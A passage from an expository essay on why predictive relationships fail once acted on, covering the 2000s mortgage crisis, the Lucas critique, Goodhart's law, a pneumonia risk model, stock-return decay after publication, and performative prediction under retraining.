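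Some analysts stayed optimistic long after prices began to fall. In its monthly reports from December 2006 through March 2007, one bank described signs of stabilisation. Its September 2007 headline was "Near the bottom", and the next, in November, began with "UGLY!" In National Mortgage News' *AEI House Price Declines Will Stay Small*, the economist Charles Calomiris says that foreclosures and falling prices feed each other but need not produce a vicious cycle. His worst case was an average fall of 4.5 percent. According to *The 2000s Housing Cycle With 2020 Hindsight*, house prices adjusted for inflation rose by nearly 80 percent between 1997 and 2006, then lost more than two thirds of that gain by 2012.

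The rating agencies were an important exception to the claim that professionals understood how defaults would respond to falling house prices. In September 2005 S&P considered a scenario in which prices fell 30 percent for half the loans in a pool and 10 percent for the other half. It predicted losses of 5.8 percent and no downgrades of investment-grade securities. Analysts at one bank replied that their loss estimate for the same scenario was more than twice as high. Investors who relied on ratings could therefore have misjudged the risk even if they had foreseen the fall in prices.

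Published reports are also an imperfect guide to what investors believed. In a comment published with Gerardi and colleagues' paper, Deborah Lucas argues from other financial indicators that many investors must have seen that large losses were possible. She thinks they took the risk deliberately because they had too little incentive to avoid it.

The pattern of borrowing is independent evidence for the optimism account. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen found that mortgage debt grew at similar rates across income groups in the 2000s. In dollars, most of the increase went to people with higher incomes, because they already had larger debts. For example, if poorer households owe an average of \$50,000 and richer ones \$200,000, a 50 percent increase adds an average of \$25,000 to each poorer household's debt and \$100,000 to each richer one's. Such a broad increase suggests that people at all income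 levels expected house prices to rise. *Crises in the Housing Market* similarly notes that prime borrowers made up a significant share of defaults between 2006 and 2011.

The economists Greg Kaplan, Kurt Mitman and Giovanni Violante reached a similar conclusion from a structural model, which simulates how households decide whether to rent, buy or borrow. They changed credit conditions and beliefs separately and found that beliefs drove most of the swing in house prices. In their model, a family that can't get a mortgage can rent a similar house instead, so easier credit turns renters into owners but adds little to the total demand for housing. The result depends on this assumption. If the houses people want to buy are rarely available to rent, easier credit brings new demand and raises prices more.

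The rise in house prices abroad is also a problem for an explanation based on American lending. Greenspan (2010), who chaired the Federal Reserve during most of the boom, observed that house prices rose sharply in nearly two dozen countries and that the American rise was no more than average. He blamed a worldwide fall in long-term interest rates, but also thought that securitised American subprime and Alt-A loans sped up the global price rise from late 2003.

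### What each account has to explain

If easy credit drove the boom, there has to be a reason why richer borrowers also took on so much debt. Di Maggio and Kermani suggest that when riskier borrowers get loans and bid up prices, other people's houses become worth more, so those owners can borrow more and bid prices up further. Lenders may also have relaxed their terms for everyone. Griffin and colleagues cite a study in which the largest loan that lenders would offer grew between 2001 and 2006 for all kinds of borrower. It is harder to explain through easy credit why booms also happened in countries with little subprime lending, and why banks and investors kept large amounts of these loans.

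Nationwide optimism does not explain why a change in bank regulation affected house prices in some counties but not in similar ones in states with different lending laws. Nor does it explain why, within a single city, prices rose and fell most where subprime and dishonest lenders were most active. Rising prices are also an obvious source of optimism, so if easier credit caused part of the rise, it caused part of the optimism too.

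Neither account predicts the steady decline in subprime loan quality particularly well. Yuliya Demyanyk and Otto Van Hemert found that quality got worse in each of the six years from 2001 to 2006, after adjusting loan performance for the characteristics of the borrower and the loan, and for economic conditions including house prices. Rapid price growth between 2003 and 2005 hid the decline, but an analyst who adjusted for prices could have detected it before the crisis.

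The decline affected fully documented loans as well as low-documentation ones, and fixed-rate loans as well as adjustable-rate ones, so missing paperwork can't be the only cause. Confidence in rising house prices could explain why lenders became less careful with every kind of loan. The study had already adjusted for house prices, so something about the loans or the borrowers was changing that the data did not record.

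The two accounts are compatible, because optimism and lending can reinforce each other. Lenders who expect prices to rise lend more freely, which pushes prices up and makes people who see the rise more optimistic. In the worked example, a lender who expects 10 percent growth because prices grew by 10 percent last year is optimistic, but lending produced half of last year's growth.

The accounts differ on how much lenders caused default forecasts to fail by acting on them. If low interest rates around the world drove house prices up and the end of those rates brought prices down, the forecasts would have failed even if no lender had acted on them. Lenders contributed to the failure to the extent that they expanded lending because few past borrowers had defaulted, and that this expansion raised the house prices that kept defaults low.

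### How much of the losses each can claim

Changes in the recorded features of loans explain very little of the rise in defaults. Gerardi and colleagues fitted a model to subprime loans from 1999 to 2004, of which 4.60 percent defaulted within 12 months. For loans from 2005 and 2006, the model predicted a rate of 4.55 percent, but the actual rate was 9.28 percent. The predicted rate barely changed because higher credit scores and other changes offset the smaller down payments.

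They then asked how well an analyst in 2004 could have predicted foreclosures with perfect knowledge of future house prices. Using Massachusetts records of home ownership from 2000 to 2004, the analyst would have predicted 63 percent of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who bought with subprime loans in 2005. Using records going back to 1990, the analyst would have predicted only a third, even though those records included an earlier fall in prices of more than 20 percent. Subprime loans to buy houses were rare in the 1990s, so the longer record had few of them from when prices were falling.

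The rest of the foreclosures could reflect worse underwriting that nobody recorded, or a stronger response to falling prices than the model allowed for. Gerardi and colleagues say that no research had separated these two explanations. The same explanations could account for the default error that remained in Rajan and colleagues' test after they supplied future prices, which was roughly half of the total for 2005 and 2006 loans.

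Suppose that falling prices caused about half of the unexpected defaults. Suppose also that easier credit caused between a fifth and a half of the rise in prices, as the two larger estimates suggest, and that it caused the same share of the fall. The loop would then have caused about 10 to 25 percent of the unexpected defaults. Other influences on prices, including optimism that did not come from lending, would have caused another 25 to 40 percent. The remaining half would have come from unrecorded changes in loans and borrowers, or from errors in how the models treated prices.

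These shares could easily be wrong. One bank's 2005 meltdown scenario came close to the actual losses by changing only the path of house prices. If its model was right, prices explain nearly all of the losses, and the loop's share doubles to between 20 and 50 percent. The studies of credit also compare counties, and the effect they measure may be larger or smaller when lending expands across the whole country.

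All of these figures take the number of loans as given. If investors had expected prices to fall, they would have demanded higher returns, lenders would have made fewer risky loans, and there would have been fewer foreclosures. A mistaken forecast of house prices therefore led to many of the losses that this division assigns to bad underwriting.

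## Why a relationship in old data may not survive a new decision rule

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained why a relationship that closely fits past data can still fail. His example is a car on a flat, dry road. Someone who records how far the driver presses the throttle, and the top speed the car then reaches, will find a very accurate relationship between the two. It is good enough for driving at any chosen speed, but it does not show how the engine works, and it can fail as soon as some part of the car changes.

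Haavelmo said that such a relationship has little autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. The more changes in its surroundings a relationship can survive, the more autonomous it is. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are highly autonomous with respect to the car, because they hold whatever state its parts are in. No calculation on past data can measure autonomy, because the data cover only the changes that happened. A relationship with little autonomy can hold for decades if nothing it depends on changes.

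He also distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much it contributed to the variation in a given set of records. A factor that never varied in the records has no factual influence, however large its potential influence. The loan officer made her calls for every low-documentation applicant, so they account for none of the differences between the loans in the files. Yet the default rate more than doubled when the lender stopped the calls.

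Haavelmo thought economists often made this mistake. Relationships in the data tend to look simpler than theory suggests, so researchers discard the parts of the theory that would have explained a later break in the relationship.

### The general condition

Let $\lambda$ be the decision rule in force, $x$ the recorded facts about a person and $y$ the outcome. A model fitted under an old rule $\lambda_0$ is still right under a new rule $\lambda_1$ only if

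$$P_{\lambda_1}(y \mid x) = P_{\lambda_0}(y \mid x).$$

To see how the two sides can come apart, let $u$ stand for the facts about the person that nobody recorded, and $a$ for what the lender or doctor does in that person's case. Then

$$P_{\lambda}(y \mid x) = \sum_{u,a} P(y \mid x, u, a)\, P_{\lambda}(u, a \mid x).$$

The term $P(y \mid x,u,a)$ describes how the outcome depends on a person's recorded facts $x$, unrecorded facts $u$ and treatment $a$. It may be highly autonomous, meaning that it stays stable when the decision rule changes. The term $P_\lambda(u,a \mid x)$ describes the mix of unrecorded facts and treatments among people with the same recorded facts, and this mix depends on the decision rule. An analyst who has only $x$ and $y$ can estimate only the product of the two terms summed over $u$ and $a$, and so can't tell how much of the result depends on the rule.

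When a lender drops a check, it changes the mix of $u$, because riskier people with the same credit score now get loans. If borrowers start to misreport their income, their true income becomes one of the unrecorded facts in $u$.

### Lucas and the Phillips curve

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned a similar argument against the large statistical models that economists were using to compare government policies. These models have the form

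$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y_t$ is now the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ is the government's policy, such as a tax rate, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, an economist feeds two paths of $x$ into the model. The comparison assumes that $\theta$ stays the same whichever path the government takes.

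Lucas objected that $\theta$ reflects the decisions of households and firms, and that those decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. If $\lambda$ describes the government's policy rule and $\eta_t$ its random departures from the rule, the model should be

$$x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t).$$

A new rule changes both the policy and how people respond to it. Data from the years under the old rule, $\lambda_0$, give an estimate of how people responded to that rule, $\theta(\lambda_0)$, but forecasting under the new rule, $\lambda_1$, requires $\theta(\lambda_1)$.

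The error can be large. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard method assumed that firms expected any credit to be permanent. Governments often want a temporary credit, because it gives firms a reason to buy during a recession instead of later. Lucas considered a credit that lasts a year and returns after an average gap of five years. With realistic values for the cost of capital and depreciation, introducing this credit raises the stock of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. He thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if the calculation allowed for delays in adjusting.

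His best-known case is the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that in Britain from 1861 to 1957, wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists found similar patterns elsewhere, and many came to believe that a government could have less unemployment if it accepted more inflation.

Lucas explained the pattern by what sellers know. When a baker finds that she can charge more for bread, she can't tell at first whether people want more bread or all prices are rising. Only in the first case is it worth baking more. She guesses that the truth is a mixture, and bakes a little more. If all sellers behave like this, total output $Y_t$ is

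$$Y_t = \bar{Y}_t + w\beta\,(\pi_t - \pi^e), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}.$$

Here $\bar{Y}_t$ is normal output (measured, like $Y_t$, in logarithms), $\pi_t$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected. The number $\beta$ measures how strongly sellers respond to a rise in the price of their own product relative to others. The weight $w$ is the share of a surprise price rise that sellers attribute to their own market. It depends on how much prices vary between markets, $\tau^2$, compared with how unpredictable the general price level is, $\sigma^2$.

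Suppose that $w\beta$ is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2 percent. In years when inflation turns out to be 4 percent, output is 1 percent above normal, and in years with no inflation it is 1 percent below. An economist who plots these years finds a reliable relationship and concludes that steady inflation of 4 percent would keep output 1 percent above normal permanently. The government tries it, but once people expect 4 percent, inflation no longer surprises them, and output returns to normal while inflation stays at 4 percent.

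The equation held throughout. The economist's mistake was leaving out expected inflation, which had not varied in the data and so had no actual influence there.

The slope of the curve also depends on policy. If $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ are equal, $w$ is one half. If a government then makes the general price level more erratic, so that $\sigma^2$ triples, $w$ falls to one quarter. The same surprise now raises output by half as much, because sellers have learned that most rises in their own prices reflect a rise in the general price level.

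Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, but observed that this was partly because forecasters corrected their equations whenever recent errors had all gone in one direction. A model that forecasters keep adjusting this way can predict the next quarter accurately and still be useless for choosing a policy that would change people's behaviour.

Some policies change behaviour immediately. People who know that a tax surcharge is temporary, for example, at once start spending a larger share of the income they have left. Lucas therefore thought some economists were wrong to hope that behaviour would change slowly enough for the old estimates to serve for a few quarters. Even where behaviour does change slowly, an adviser who looks only a few quarters ahead will leave out harm that the policy causes later.

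### Goodhart's law and the mortgage market

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made the related observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. He was discussing attempts to control the British money supply. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

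Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique overlap, but Goodhart's law concerns a regularity that somebody is relying on, while the Lucas critique applies to any change of policy, whatever the reason for it. A government that began printing money to pay for a war would shift the Phillips curve even if its officials had never heard of it. Lucas also attributes the collapse of a regularity to people's expectations, a mechanism that Goodhart's law on its own doesn't provide.

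Different parts of the mortgage story fit different descriptions.

| What happened | Why the old relationship failed | Closest description |
|---|---|---|
| The loan officer in the invented example stopped her calls | The same credit score now covered riskier borrowers, although no applicant had changed | Low autonomy |
| Lenders sold more of their loans and, according to Rajan and colleagues, checked applicants less | Checking no longer paid | Lucas critique |
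| Borrowers and brokers overstated incomes that nobody verified | The recorded figure no longer measured income | Goodhart's law |
| More lending pushed up house prices | Prices moved, although their effect on default could stay the same | None of these |

Economists often use "the Lucas critique" for all such failures. But in the simplest version of the loan officer example, the applicants don't respond to anything, so the example fits Haavelmo's account but not Lucas's argument about expectations.

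Borrowers overstated their income because they expected lenders not to check it, which fits both Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique. Credit scores fit less clearly. Lenders relied on them at least as heavily as on income, so by Goodhart's law borrowers should have manipulated them too, but the evidence suggests that few did. The default rate at a given score rose anyway, so a measure that few people manipulate can still become a poor predictor if an institution drops the other checks it used.

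### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In a medical example, patients had no chance to exploit the model that predicted their outcomes. In 1997 Gregory Cooper and colleagues published a comparison of methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, using the records of 14,199 patients. They aimed to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. During this work, a rule-learning method produced a readable rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

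Because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In the notation above, $a$ was intensive care for nearly everyone with asthma. The rule described outcomes for asthmatic patients who received that care, and a hospital that used the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that lowered their death rate.

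In an invented example, 5 percent of asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care, but 20 percent would die at home. Among other patients, 10 percent die. A hospital that sends home the patients with the lowest recorded risk will start with the asthmatic ones, and their death rate will rise from 5 to 20 percent. The 5 percent figure was correct until the hospital acted on it, so this would be a reflexive failure in the strict sense.

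Greater accuracy would not have helped. The most accurate method in the comparison was a neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression. The researchers still considered it too risky to use on patients, because it had probably learned the asthma pattern from the same records and nobody could inspect it for similar patterns they had not thought of.

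Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, returned to these records with colleagues in 2015. They fitted a model that was about as accurate as the network but that doctors could read one factor at a time. The asthma pattern reappeared, and the model also predicted lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. A doctor can delete such a term from a readable model, but no one can estimate the correct value from these records because they include too few asthmatic patients who received ordinary care.

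No hospital sent patients home because of the asthma rule, so nobody has measured the harm it would have done. The explanation is based on the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treated these patients, not on a trial in which some went without intensive care.

### Stock returns after publication

In finance, people act on published forecasts, and researchers can measure the effect. Suppose a study correctly reports that a certain kind of stock, priced at \$100, is worth \$110 a year later on average. If readers buy it and push the price up to \$106, the return falls from 10 percent to less than 4 percent.

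McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, estimated the size of this effect. They took 97 characteristics that 80 studies had found to predict which American stocks would outperform others. For most characteristics, they formed a portfolio by buying the fifth of stocks predicted to do best and selling short the fifth predicted to do worst. (A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, gaining if the price falls.) They then compared the returns in three periods.

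| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the original study | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the study's data ended, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% |

Returns can fall because of overfitting. Researchers test many characteristics and publish those that worked, some of which worked by luck. Lucky results shouldn't persist in new data, so returns should drop once the sample ends, even before publication. Returns can also fall because investors trade on the result, which most can do only after publication. Measuring returns between the end of the sample and publication therefore helps to separate the two causes.

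McLean and Pontiff compare each predictor with its own earlier record and estimate that returns were 26 percent lower in the interval before publication and 58 percent lower after it. They assume overfitting explains at most 26 percentage points of the decline, since some investors will have read drafts and traded early. On that assumption, publication explains at least the remaining 32 percentage points.

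Several other results suggest that investors were trading on the studies. After publication, trading in the relevant stocks increased, and short selling rose in the stocks that the studies predicted would do badly. Returns after publication stayed higher for predictors that relied on stocks that are expensive or risky to trade. Returns also fell the most for the predictors with the highest original returns, but this is weaker evidence because high returns, though they attract traders, are also the most likely to be partly due to luck.

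The timing fits neither explanation perfectly. If luck had inflated the original results, returns should have dropped as soon as the data ended, but for the first 12 months they were as high as before. Monthly returns then fell by more than 0.20 percentage points. They changed little at publication, stayed near that level for two years afterward, and fell again in the third year. Estimates for such short intervals are imprecise, and, as McLean and Pontiff point out, some investors may not read a paper until years after it appears.

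The shares of the decline attributed to overfitting and to trading also depend on the method. Trading became cheaper over these decades, which could have reduced returns even if nobody read the journals. When McLean and Pontiff removed such trends by comparing predictors only within the same month, the total decline was 53 percent, and the part that came with publication shrank from 32 to about 23 percent of the original return. An earlier draft with the same title, McLean and Pontiff (2013), covered 82 predictors and put the decline at about 10 percent between the end of the original sample and publication, and about 35 percent after publication, a difference of 25 points.

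Later research makes it less certain how much of the decline publication caused. Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann compared published predictors with others they found by mechanically searching thousands of accounting ratios. After the original data ended, the published predictors kept an average of 53 percent of their returns and the mechanically found ones 51 percent. These had not appeared in journals, so their decline must have come from overfitting, general changes in the market or traders who had found the same patterns themselves. If those causes can halve the returns of unpublished predictors, they may explain most of the decline in published ones too.

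Evidence from other countries gives more support to the idea that trading on published predictors weakens them. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. If the predictors had worked purely by luck, they should not have worked in other countries at all. The decline may be limited to the United States because American stocks are cheaper to trade and attract more investors who follow this research. But researchers had discovered most of these predictors in American data, so overfitting would have inflated early returns mainly in the United States, and part of the difference between countries could come from that inflation disappearing.

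Researchers also disagree about how many of the original findings were sound. Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang tested 452 predictors and found that 65 percent failed the usual test of statistical significance once they gave very small companies less weight. Chen and Zimmermann followed the original methods more closely and reproduced 98 percent of the 161 predictors that the original studies had found clearly significant. Both results can be right if many predictors work mainly among very small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade.

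Trading on published research probably reduces predictors' returns in the United States, but the effect could be much smaller than 32 percent. Few predictors seem to disappear altogether. McLean and Pontiff's data rule out a complete disappearance on average, since their main estimate is that 42 percent of the original return remained.

### When old estimates are good enough

The main reply to Lucas is that most policy changes are too small to alter people's behaviour. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when this is true for a central bank.

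In their model, the bank follows one of two rules, one for slow growth of the money supply and one for fast growth, and occasionally switches between them. People can observe how fast money is growing but not which rule the bank is following, so they keep updating the probability of each. An unexpected increase in money has a direct effect on prices and output, which a model fitted to the slow-growth years predicts correctly. The increase may also persuade people that the bank has switched rules. If it does, they change how they set prices, and the fitted model's predictions become inaccurate.

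Leeper and Zha compare the direct effect of an intervention with how much such effects normally vary. They call the intervention modest if its effect is well below 2 standard deviations. A modest intervention looks like ordinary variation under the existing rule, so people have no reason to think the rule has changed.

They then simulated two ways of delivering the same total increase, in a case where money normally grows about 3 percent a year under one rule and 13 percent under the other.

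- **Spread over 48 months.** Each monthly increase was only two thirds of a standard deviation. But people's confidence that the slow-growth rule still applied fell from 98 to about 4 percent. Their new expectations lowered output by nearly 4 percent, which cancelled the direct gain.
- **Packed into four months.** Each increase was eight standard deviations, and people quickly became almost certain that the rule had changed. When the increases stopped, they went back to their old belief. Four years after the start, the effect on expectations had almost vanished.

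A small change that persists can therefore reduce a model's accuracy more than a large one that soon ends. The effect also depends on how far apart people believe the possible rules to be. When Leeper and Zha used growth rates of 6.4 and 9.4 percent, which are closer to American experience, even the persistent increase hardly affected expectations. They conclude that many of the options the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest enough for a model fitted to past data to forecast their effects reliably.

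Economists also disagree about how much the Lucas critique explains in practice. In 1965 American unemployment was 4.5 percent and inflation was 1.6 percent. By 1975 they had risen to 8.5 and 9.1 percent, which looked like the collapse of the Phillips curve that Lucas had described. Many Keynesian economists replied that the old relationship had failed mainly because of outside shocks, such as the sharp rise in oil and food prices, rather than because people had adapted to a new policy.

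Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the research in 1995 and found little direct evidence that the Lucas critique mattered for the models economists used. Jesper Lindé argued in 2001 that the usual tests would probably miss its effects. He simulated an economy in which behaviour changed with policy, and the tests often failed to detect the change in samples of realistic length. When such tests find no change, that is therefore a weak reason to trust an old estimate.

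More recently, Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf showed that past data can sometimes be enough to predict the effects of a new rule. In many standard models, the central bank's rule affects people's behavior only through the interest rates it leads them to expect. Economists can use past surprises about current and future rates to estimate how people respond to different expected paths. If those surprises were varied enough, economists can combine the responses to match the path people would expect under the new rule. For mortgages, the equivalent would have been records of how borrowers and brokers behaved when they expected no check, and early records contained few such cases.

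### What made the lending change large

Some relaxations of lending standards seem to have been modest. When Freddie Mac loosened its income limits in the 1990s, it still expected lenders to document their files, so an applicant gained little by lying about income. Rajan and colleagues' placebo test also suggests that default models still worked at the end of the 1990s.

A lender could also have dropped proof of income on a small scale, by quietly skipping the check on one application in a hundred, chosen at random. Few applicants would have known, and no broker could have planned around it. The lender would have learned how loans without the check performed while everyone still expected one, but not how people behave once they know the check is gone.

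Lenders advertised loans without proof of income and kept offering them for years. That gave brokers time to learn which applicants to steer towards these loans. This resembles the intervention that Leeper and Zha spread over 48 months, because people had good reason to believe that the rule had changed.

Many lenders also made the change together. The change was modest for a single small lender, which could hardly move house prices alone. Such a lender had little warning from its own experience of what would happen when the whole market did the same.

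The securitised share of subprime loans grew gradually, by roughly six percentage points a year between 1997 and 2006, but lenders' behaviour can still change suddenly. In the earlier invented example, with its 75 percent threshold, the lender would still refuse a known bad risk after the share of loans sold rose from 30 to 70 percent, but would accept it after a further rise to 80 percent.

Leeper and Zha's test compares a change with past variation, so it can miss a threshold of this kind. A lender selling 70 percent of its loans could have seen its loan sales rise for years while its officers still rejected every applicant they knew to be a bad risk.

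## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has changed

When a model mispredicts mortgage defaults, the obvious remedy is to refit it to newer loans. Machine learning engineers call this retraining, and they usually do it when new data stop resembling the data a model learned from. Refitting Rajan and colleagues' mortgage model every year helped somewhat, cutting its error on 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 percentage points.

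Delay probably explains part of the remaining error. Borrowers take months or years to default, so each new model learned from loans lenders had made under earlier standards. But retraining can fail even if a lender learns the outcomes at once. The lender changes its checks again in response to the new forecast, which soon makes the new model out of date too. Whether this process settles depends on how strongly people react to the forecast.

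### Why a correct forecast usually exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because public forecasts can be self-defeating. But in 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, showed mathematically that under fairly weak conditions, at least one forecast is still correct after people have reacted to it.

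Let $R(f)$ be the default rate that results when a forecaster publishes a rate of $f$, both in percent. The prediction error is $R(f) - f$. For a forecast of 0 the error can't be negative, because the default rate can't fall below 0, and for a forecast of 100 it can't be positive, because the default rate can't exceed 100. If $R$ has no jumps, the error must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 100, and that forecast is a fixed point. When a forecaster predicts several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used.

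The earlier Covid-19 example had no fixed point because the policy makers' response jumped at a probability of one half. Default rates and vote shares also move in jumps, because they are based on whole numbers of loans and votes, but in a large population these jumps are tiny. If people otherwise respond smoothly, some forecast will be very nearly correct even after they act on it.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is making a correct private prediction, one the forecaster keeps secret. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, replies that making a correct public prediction is also very demanding, because the forecaster has to know $R$, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the default rate is $8 - 0.6f$ percent when lenders fully believe the forecast $f$, so the correct forecast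 is 5 percent. If they react half as strongly, the rate is $8 - 0.3f$ percent and the correct forecast is about 6.2 percent.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a more realistic setting, a whole economy of people trading under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version.

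### When trial and error finds it

A lender that doesn't know $R$ can look for the fixed point by retraining. It lends based on a forecast, observes the default rate and uses that rate as its next forecast. Suppose two lenders both tighten their checks when the forecast rises, but the second reacts twice as strongly.

| Round | Forecast when defaults are $8 - 0.6f$ | Forecast when defaults are $11 - 1.2f$ |
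|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The correct forecast is 5 percent for both lenders. Each round multiplies the first lender's distance from 5 by 0.6 and the second lender's by 1.2, so the first lender's forecasts settle toward 5 percent and the second lender's swing more and more widely around it. By the tenth round the second lender forecasts no defaults. It then relaxes its checks and 11 percent of its borrowers default, so it forecasts 11 percent, tightens its checks enough that nobody defaults, and the cycle repeats.

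The second lender could avoid this by changing its forecast more cautiously. If it moves only halfway to the observed rate each time, its forecast goes from 4 percent to 5.1 and then to 4.99. This works because a higher forecast makes the lender act in a way that lowers defaults. Smaller updates don't help when a forecast is strongly self-fulfilling. If the default rate is $1.2f - 1$, the correct forecast is again 5 percent, but a lender that starts at 6 will keep moving upward, and updating halfway only slows the rise.

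A lender can forecast defaults correctly and still lose money. Suppose that interest income covers its losses only if no more than 4 percent of borrowers default. At the fixed point, the lender correctly forecasts 5 percent and loses money on every batch of loans. Retraining won't change this because there is no error left to correct. The first lender could bring defaults down to 4 percent by checking applicants as strictly as it now does when the forecast is 6.7 percent, but it would have to change its decision rule to do so.

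### Several lenders retraining at once

Retraining may settle for one lender alone but not when its competitors retrain too. Suppose that applicants whom lender B refuses go to lender A, and the reverse. With forecasts $f_A$ and $f_B$, the default rates are

$$R_A = 5 - 0.6f_A + 0.6f_B, \qquad R_B = 5 - 0.6f_B + 0.6f_A.$$

If B keeps its forecast at 5 percent, A's default rate is $8 - 0.6f_A$, as in the first example, and A's retraining converges. If both lenders retrain, with A starting at 4 percent and B at 6, A's forecast moves to 6.2, 3.6 and then 6.7, while B's moves to 3.8, 6.4 and then 3.3. The swings grow because each lender's correction adds to the other's error, even though neither lender reacts more strongly than before.

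*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a general condition for this. It uses a matrix to record how strongly each learner's model can affect which model is best for itself and for every other learner. The matrix's spectral radius measures how much repeated retraining can amplify a disturbance in the long run. If it is below 1, all the learners converge to a single stable outcome. Above 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed. In the example, every entry is 0.6 and the spectral radius is 1.2, so the learners may not converge. The paper constructs cases above the threshold in which learners with only local information keep making losses for a long time, however they retrain, but it doesn't show that every such system fails.

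*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows that several forecasters of the same outcome can move from stability to mathematical chaos if they update too quickly. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) applies this framework to two banks that choose approval thresholds and interest rates. Borrowers pick the better offer, so the data each bank collects depend on both banks' rules.

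### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea of a fixed point from a single forecast to a whole machine learning model. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that retraining changes. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of the data that result when people use the model. For a case $Z$, the loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how far the model's prediction was from the outcome. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

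$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Stability involves comparing models on one fixed set of data, while optimality accounts for the different data another model would have produced. An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows why the two can differ. Before a bank uses a model, 70 percent of a group of borrowers repay. Once the bank uses the model, it offers better terms when the forecast repayment rate is higher. Better terms make repayment easier, so the actual rate becomes 60 percent plus 0.2 times the forecast.

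| Model | Forecast repayment rate | Actual repayment rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old data | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal forecast is nearly 7 points too high, but it still has the lowest average error because the better terms make repayment more common. Repayment is easier to predict when it happens 77 percent of the time than when it happens 75 percent of the time, which is where a bank that only retrains would stop.

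Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the data change when the model changes, using the earth mover's distance, the least average distance data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $\beta$ limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change with the data or the parameters, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the loss curves upward around the best model. When $\gamma$ is high, a small change in the data can't move the best model far.

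If two models differ by a distance $d$, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, and the models retrained on those data differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$. When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the models closer together, as the factor of 0.6 did in the lending example. If the ratio is 0.6, the theorem guarantees that 12 rounds will reduce the distance from the stable model at least a hundredfold.

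Without these conditions, retraining can fail even if people react very little. Perdomo and colleagues give a case in which the loss has no curvature, so the best model always lies at one end of the permitted range. Even a tiny change in the data can make the best model jump to the other end, and repeated retraining alternates between the two ends without ever settling.

They also show that when the loss function is strongly curved and people react weakly, every stable model lies close to every optimal one, so a bank that settles on a stable model loses little accuracy. When people react more strongly, the optimal model may be far from the stable one and hard to find. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that anyone can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once on the data its use produced. To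 confirm that a model is optimal, a bank would have to know how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would produce. It can't safely learn this by trying them all, since some would be disastrous lending policies.

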